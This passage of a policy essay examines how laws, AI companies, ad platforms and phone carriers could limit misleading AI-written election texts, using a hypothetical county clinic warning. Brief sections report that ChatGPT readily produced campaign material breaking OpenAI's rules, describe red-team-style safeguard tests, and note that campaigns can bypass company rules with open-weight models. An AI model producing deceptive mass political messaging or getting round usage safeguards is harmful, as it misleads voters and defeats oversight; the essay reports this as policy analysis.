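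Under the EU regulation, journalists, approved researchers, civil society groups, election observers and political actors, including rival parties, can also ask the companies involved for their records on an advertisement. The records must cover the sponsor, the money and the advertisement or campaign concerned, but the regulation doesn't clearly entitle anyone to the wording of every version. Companies have up to a month to reply, by which time the election may be over. In the last month before a vote, national authorities can demand the same records within 48 hours, though smaller companies get more time.

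A better archive for texts would require campaigns to deposit each version when they send it, with the number of recipients and a description of the group. Smaller publishers have 72 hours to add an advertisement to the EU repository. Under that rule, a text sent on Saturday evening might not appear until after the polls closed on Tuesday.

Conversations with AI assistants are harder to archive, because publishing them would expose what voters wrote about their health or money. The campaign could instead deposit its opening text, the instructions it gave the assistant and the material the assistant draws on. That wouldn't reveal every forecast the assistant made, but it would show whether the campaign had told it to stress the clinic to one group and the fire station to another. Reporters could also question the assistant themselves. Carroll says that anyone who gets a text from Convos can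 write back at any time until the election and ask anything about the campaign.

Even a complete archive would not refute a campaign that sent everyone the same forecast of what "could" happen. But it would let rivals answer a claim they might otherwise never see. American courts assume rivals can answer when they prefer counterspeech to punishment. In a county with few reporters, supporters of Measure 5 would probably be the archive's main readers. They would look for contradictions in their opponents' texts and ignore those in their own.

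### Objections to disclosure

Testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025) made a good case for labels, arguing that they inform voters without restricting speech and let voters decide what to do with the information. This approach works only if the label gives voters useful information. Most political consultants already use AI at least weekly, so a rule covering all AI-written text could put the same notice on many messages, and readers would soon ignore it as they do most fine print.

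A label that people notice can penalize honest senders. A volunteer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a true sentence about the clinic's budget would have to label it, while a consultant who wrote a misleading forecast by hand would not. Gallegos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. North Dakota avoids this unfairness by exempting AI-generated text, but as a result its law doesn't cover the clinic warning. A requirement to disclose chatbots is easier to defend because it applies only when people are conversing with a machine.

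American courts also limit the government's power to make people add words to their own speech. They have been most willing to uphold sponsor notices. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that make the sponsors of broadcast election advertisements identify themselves. An AI label is more open to legal challenge. A state would have to show what the label achieves, and opponents could point out that readers in the main experiment were just as persuaded when they saw the label. The state could reply that voters are entitled to know who or what is addressing them, whether or not it changes their minds.

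A closer precedent for an archive is a 2019 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in favor of newspapers that objected to a Maryland law requiring them to publish details of the online political ads they carried. A law that put the duty on campaigns instead would look more like ordinary sponsor disclosure and might survive a court challenge, but it would need an exception for small groups. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A few patients texting their neighbors about Measure 5 would have much the same claim to anonymity.

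## Rules set by platforms, phone carriers and AI companies

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. An AI company can refuse to write "your clinic could close", a platform can refuse to run it as an advertisement, and a phone carrier can refuse to deliver it, even though a law banning that sentence would probably fail in court. During the 2026 midterms, OpenAI barred campaigns from using its models to write any mass messages, true or false. Anthropic barred messages tailored with voters' data, and Google had no specific rule against either. A campaign refused by one AI company could use another company's model. Carriers are much harder to avoid, but their rules mostly concern who is texting and whether recipients agreed to be texted.

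### The company whose model writes the warning

OpenAI had the strictest rules of the three. Its help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The advocacy can be "direct or implied", so the clinic text counts even though it never tells the reader how to vote. Campaigns may not use OpenAI's models to create mass texts or emails, to write versions for particular groups or people, or to decide which voter should get which message. These uses are banned even if a staff member reviews each message. Campaigns also may not build chatbots that talk to voters, so an AI texting company such as Convos would need a different model.

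OpenAI does let campaigns use its models for research, internal memos and data analysis, and to help draft a speech or script that a person will deliver. A canvasser could therefore use ChatGPT to prepare a doorstep warning that the clinic could close, but the campaign could not use it to write the same warning as a mass text. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI confirmed in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that the ban still applied and that it would run no political advertisements on its own platform.

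The rule is hard to apply to a single request because OpenAI also permits "everyday writing". Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a sentence about the clinic may plan to read it aloud at a meeting or to text it to 50,000 people.

Anthropic has relaxed its rules twice since the last presidential election. Anthropic (2024) prohibited all campaigning with its Claude models, including promoting an issue or asking for votes. Users objected that the ban also hindered policy research and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to voter targeting. From September 2025, the opponents of Measure 5 could have asked Claude to write the clinic text, but they could not have used it for "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed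 at gaming AI answers*).

Anthropic has since dropped its ban on personalized targeting. It published the new policy on October 8, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), but the policy did not take effect until November 12, nine days after the election. The ban therefore applied throughout the midterm campaign but will not apply to the next one unless Anthropic restores it.

Several rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) still affect campaign texts. Users may not hide who sponsors a message or send voters automated mass messages that conceal their artificial origin. A chatbot that talks to the public has to disclose that it is AI at the start of each session or in the product itself. Anthropic also forbids misusing health data or getting it without permission, which could stop a campaign from giving Claude a list of clinic patients.

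The policy also bans "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including information about policies. This is broader than South Australia's law, which covers only statements of fact. As written, the ban covers the "could" version of the clinic warning if readers take the warning to mean that somebody has proposed a closure. But Anthropic sees only what the user types, so it would rarely know whether the county's budget justified the warning, whereas a false election date is easy to check.

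Google's rules are the loosest of the three. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" when the user makes them to deceive, but it does not mention campaign messages or voter targeting. The false claim that the county board has already voted would probably break this rule. The "could" version would break it only if the campaign meant to deceive, and Google would have trouble proving that.

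The table shows what each company allowed on election day. Its general rules against deception applied in every case.

| Use of the model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script for a canvasser to speak | Allowed | Allowed | No specific rule |
| One text for every voter | Barred | Allowed | No specific rule |
| Texts written from data about each voter | Barred | Barred until November 12 | No specific rule |
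| A chatbot that answers voters | Barred | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI | No specific rule |

Smaller companies' policies vary as much. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the search company Perplexity prohibits campaign use and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no clear election policy.

### Whether the models follow the rules

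*The Washington Post* found before the 2024 election that ChatGPT would readily produce material that broke OpenAI's campaign rules, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid account to produce personalized campaign advertisements for various kinds of voter in about five minutes. Both tests used models that OpenAI has since replaced, and nobody appears to have published a similar independent test of the rules that applied in the 2026 midterms.

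For *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic tested its own models on 600 requests it had written. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations, where the user worked step by step toward a covert influence campaign, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time.

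These scores are little help in judging how models handle loss warnings. Anthropic treated creating campaign content as a legitimate request, so if its test had included the clinic text, a refusal would probably have counted as an error. The test would show a problem only if the request was recognizably deceptive, and a campaign has no reason to mention in its request that nobody has proposed closing the clinic.

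Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) also reports on a sample of 250,000 real conversations from one week. About 0.002% of them, or about five, contained requests that violated the company's election policies. This count is a poor measure of harm to voters, since a campaign needs only one conversation to write a text that it sends to a million people. A texting company would also normally connect its software to a model directly, without using the consumer app.

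### Models that anyone can run

A campaign can avoid all of these rules by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can attach conditions to the download. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, as Bernard notes. But Meta can't see what a campaign writes on its own machine or cut off its access. Other developers release models under licenses with no terms about campaigning.

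Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones. This matters little for a 45-character text but may matter more for a long conversation about the county budget, where a weaker model could make more factual errors. Running an assistant for thousands of voters also takes some technical skill, so large AI companies' rules probably still slow down the smallest campaigns and the least determined ones.

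### The platform that runs the advertisement

Suppose the opponents of Measure 5 turn their text into an online advertisement. Google's *Political content* policy lets only verified advertisers run election advertisements in the United States, and they must follow disclosure rules and targeting limits. Since 2020 those limits have allowed targeting by age, gender and postal code but not by a campaign's own list of voters.

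However, Google's definition of an American election advertisement covers state and territory ballot measures but does not mention county ones. An advertisement about Measure 5 that featured no party or state politician would apparently fall outside it. Google has separate restrictions on political advertising in some places, but elsewhere the campaign would only have to follow local law and Google's ordinary advertising rules. The limits would therefore not apply in the kind of contest where voters hear least from other sources.

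Meta's definition is wider and includes ballot initiatives generally. Advertisers have to confirm their identity and say who paid. In 2022 Meta removed targeting options based on people's interest in health causes or political beliefs, though advertisers could still upload their own contact lists. Before the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections, it refused new political advertisements in the last week of the campaign. A rule like that stops a campaign from launching any new warning, regardless of its content, too late for opponents to answer.

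TikTok and X, then called Twitter, banned political advertising in 2019. X began accepting it again in the United States in 2023. All four companies have rules against false information about how to vote. Their rules on AI-generated material cover realistic images, audio and video, so none of them would label a written sentence about the clinic as AI-generated. Because of Section 230, they are seldom liable for what they leave up.

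### Fact-checking at Meta

From 2016 to 2025, Meta paid outside organizations to check claims on Facebook, and later on Instagram, in the United States. If a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta labeled the post, showed it to fewer people, and rejected advertisements containing the same claim. Fact-checkers could rate only claims they could verify. Opinions were generally exempt, and fact-checkers could not rate a bare prediction such as "your clinic could close."

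Meta also exempted politicians from fact-checking, arguing that private companies shouldn't referee what politicians say and that voters should judge it for themselves. Under its rules, a fact-checker could have rated the ballot committee's claim that the county board had already voted to close the clinic, but not the same claim in a board candidate's own advertisement. Yet candidates are the speakers whom voters might most expect to know the board's plans.

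In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system like the one on X. Users propose notes on a post, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Meta does not limit a post's reach when a note is added.

Notes have one advantage over fact-checks for this kind of warning, which is that their writers can add missing context, such as "No official has proposed closing the clinic," without having to call the post false. But supporters and opponents of Measure 5 would both have to find the note helpful, and a county may not have enough active users on either side to produce one before the vote. Meta also did not allow notes on paid advertisements when it launched the system. Notes would not help with text messages, which other users can't see.

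### Leaving the European Union

Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU in response to the EU's regulation on such advertising. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both had stopped by the time the regulation applied in full in October 2025. Google objected to the regulation's broad definition of political advertising, and Meta complained of unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty.

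For a campaign in the EU, the platforms' withdrawal from political advertising is close to a ban on advertising where it is most useful, which is more than the regulation required. A party can still post a warning for free, and one with many followers or skill at writing alarming posts can still reach a large audience. A new party with few followers has lost an inexpensive way to introduce itself. The withdrawal stops honest paid forecasts as well as misleading ones, and voters see fewer advertisements with the labels that lawmakers wanted.

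### The carrier that delivers the text

American carriers require organizations to register before sending mass texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. Each sender gives a company called The Campaign Registry its legal name, tax number, sample messages and an explanation of how recipients agreed to be texted. ("Campaign" here means any texting program, political or not.) Political committees usually also verify their identity through a nonprofit called Campaign Verify. Carriers block texts from unregistered senders, and some cap the number of texts based on how thoroughly the sender has been vetted.

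Registration makes it harder to send anonymous warnings like the letters about demolished houses in Canberra, but it does little to control the content of messages. The opponents of Measure 5 could submit a polite sample and later send a more alarming text, and a sample can't represent thousands of different replies by an AI assistant.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to have a person's consent before using an automatic dialing system to call or text their cell phone. But in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a system counts as an automatic dialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns text numbers from voter lists, so the consent requirement usually doesn't apply to them. The national Do Not Call list doesn't cover political calls either.

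The same law treats AI voices more strictly. After the robocalls that imitated President Biden, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the act. A campaign therefore needs consent to call a patient's cell phone with an AI voice that says her clinic could close, but it usually doesn't need consent to send her the same sentence in writing.

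Carriers ask for more than the law does. Their trade association, CTIA, advises senders to get consent before texting people and to stop when someone replies "STOP." But enforcement is loose enough that VoteAmerica could send 25 million texts to people who had not signed up for them.

### Why limits on volume, data and consent can reach a forecast

Whoever enforces a rule against misleading forecasts has to decide what readers take "could" to mean and how likely the closure is. A carrier can enforce a consent rule by asking for a record of who signed up. It doesn't have to judge a claim about property taxes, and the campaign can't avoid the rule by rewording its warning.

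Suppose the opponents have a list of 50,000 voters, of whom 5,000 have agreed to get texts. If the "could" version wrongly convinces 4 in 100 readers that the clinic is doomed, a strict consent rule cuts the number misled from 2,000 to 200. But it also reduces honest mobilization by the same proportion, so an accurate reminder would bring out about 12 extra voters instead of 125. People who sign up are also likely to be regular voters already, so the reminder could bring out even fewer.

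Limiting the data campaigns can use to choose recipients would do less damage to honest campaigns. A campaign that couldn't use health records or purchased profiles could still text every voter in the county. It would lose little persuasive power, since tailoring added little in experiments. But if it sent conflicting forecasts aimed at patients and rural residents, both groups would see all of them, and so would supporters of the measure.

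Governments can impose some of these limits. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the consultants' trade group argued that the ban on automated calls to cell phones violated the First Amendment because Congress had exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption favored some speech over other speech, but it struck down only the exemption and left the ban in place for political callers. The case suggests that American courts will accept a rule about consent more readily than a rule about misleading claims, provided that the consent rule applies to every subject.

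### The burden on small campaigns

Registration and consent rules favor organizations that already have staff, money and long lists of supporters. A national party can spread the cost of compliance over millions of texts. A group of patients who learn about Measure 5 six weeks before the vote has to complete the paperwork, wait for approval and build a list from nothing. If a carrier limited the group to 2,000 texts a day, reaching 50,000 voters would take 25 days.

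OpenAI's ban burdens a small campaign less than this does, because AI saves only about $100 on a single text and the patients could write "your clinic could close" themselves. The ban matters more to a campaign that wants fifty versions of a text or an assistant that talks to thousands of people. Larger campaigns are more likely to want those, but they are also better able to run an open-weight model instead.

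Carriers could reduce the burden by exempting small senders, as courts have done for people who hand out unsigned leaflets. A threshold of, say, fewer than 1,000 texts would cover neighbors who text each other about the clinic. The exemption would need a way to stop a consultant from splitting one large program among fifty small committees to qualify.

### Private companies as referees

The more serious objection is that companies make these rules without a vote and can change them at any time. Within about two and a half years, Anthropic went from banning all campaign content to dropping its rule on voter targeting. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking program two weeks before a president who had attacked the company took office. A campaign that loses access in the last week before an election can appeal only to the company. Rijo notes that Anthropic's new policy lets it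 act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old one referred to learning of one.

Commercial and political pressure can also influence the rules. Bernard describes how a Democratic senator demanded that companies do more about deceptive election content, while people on the right say their models are biased against conservatives. A company under pressure from both sides may prefer a rule that is easy to defend, such as OpenAI's ban on all mass campaign messages, to one that requires it to judge a forecast about a clinic. The senator's request was lawful, but the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't use threats to make a company suppress speech for them.

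These companies' rules matter less when a campaign can easily go elsewhere. A campaign can switch AI models in an afternoon, and if Meta rejects its advertisement it can buy space from Google or a local newspaper. But three national carriers serve most American cell phones, and a campaign can't text a Verizon customer if Verizon blocks it. In 2007 Verizon refused to let the abortion-rights group NARAL text people who had signed up for its messages, saying the subject was controversial. It reversed the decision within days of a report in *The New York Times*. Carriers are therefore in the best position to limit mass warnings, but they also have the most power to silence a legitimate campaign. That is a good reason to limit their rules to the sender's identity, the recipient's consent and the volume of messages, and not to let them regulate what a message predicts.
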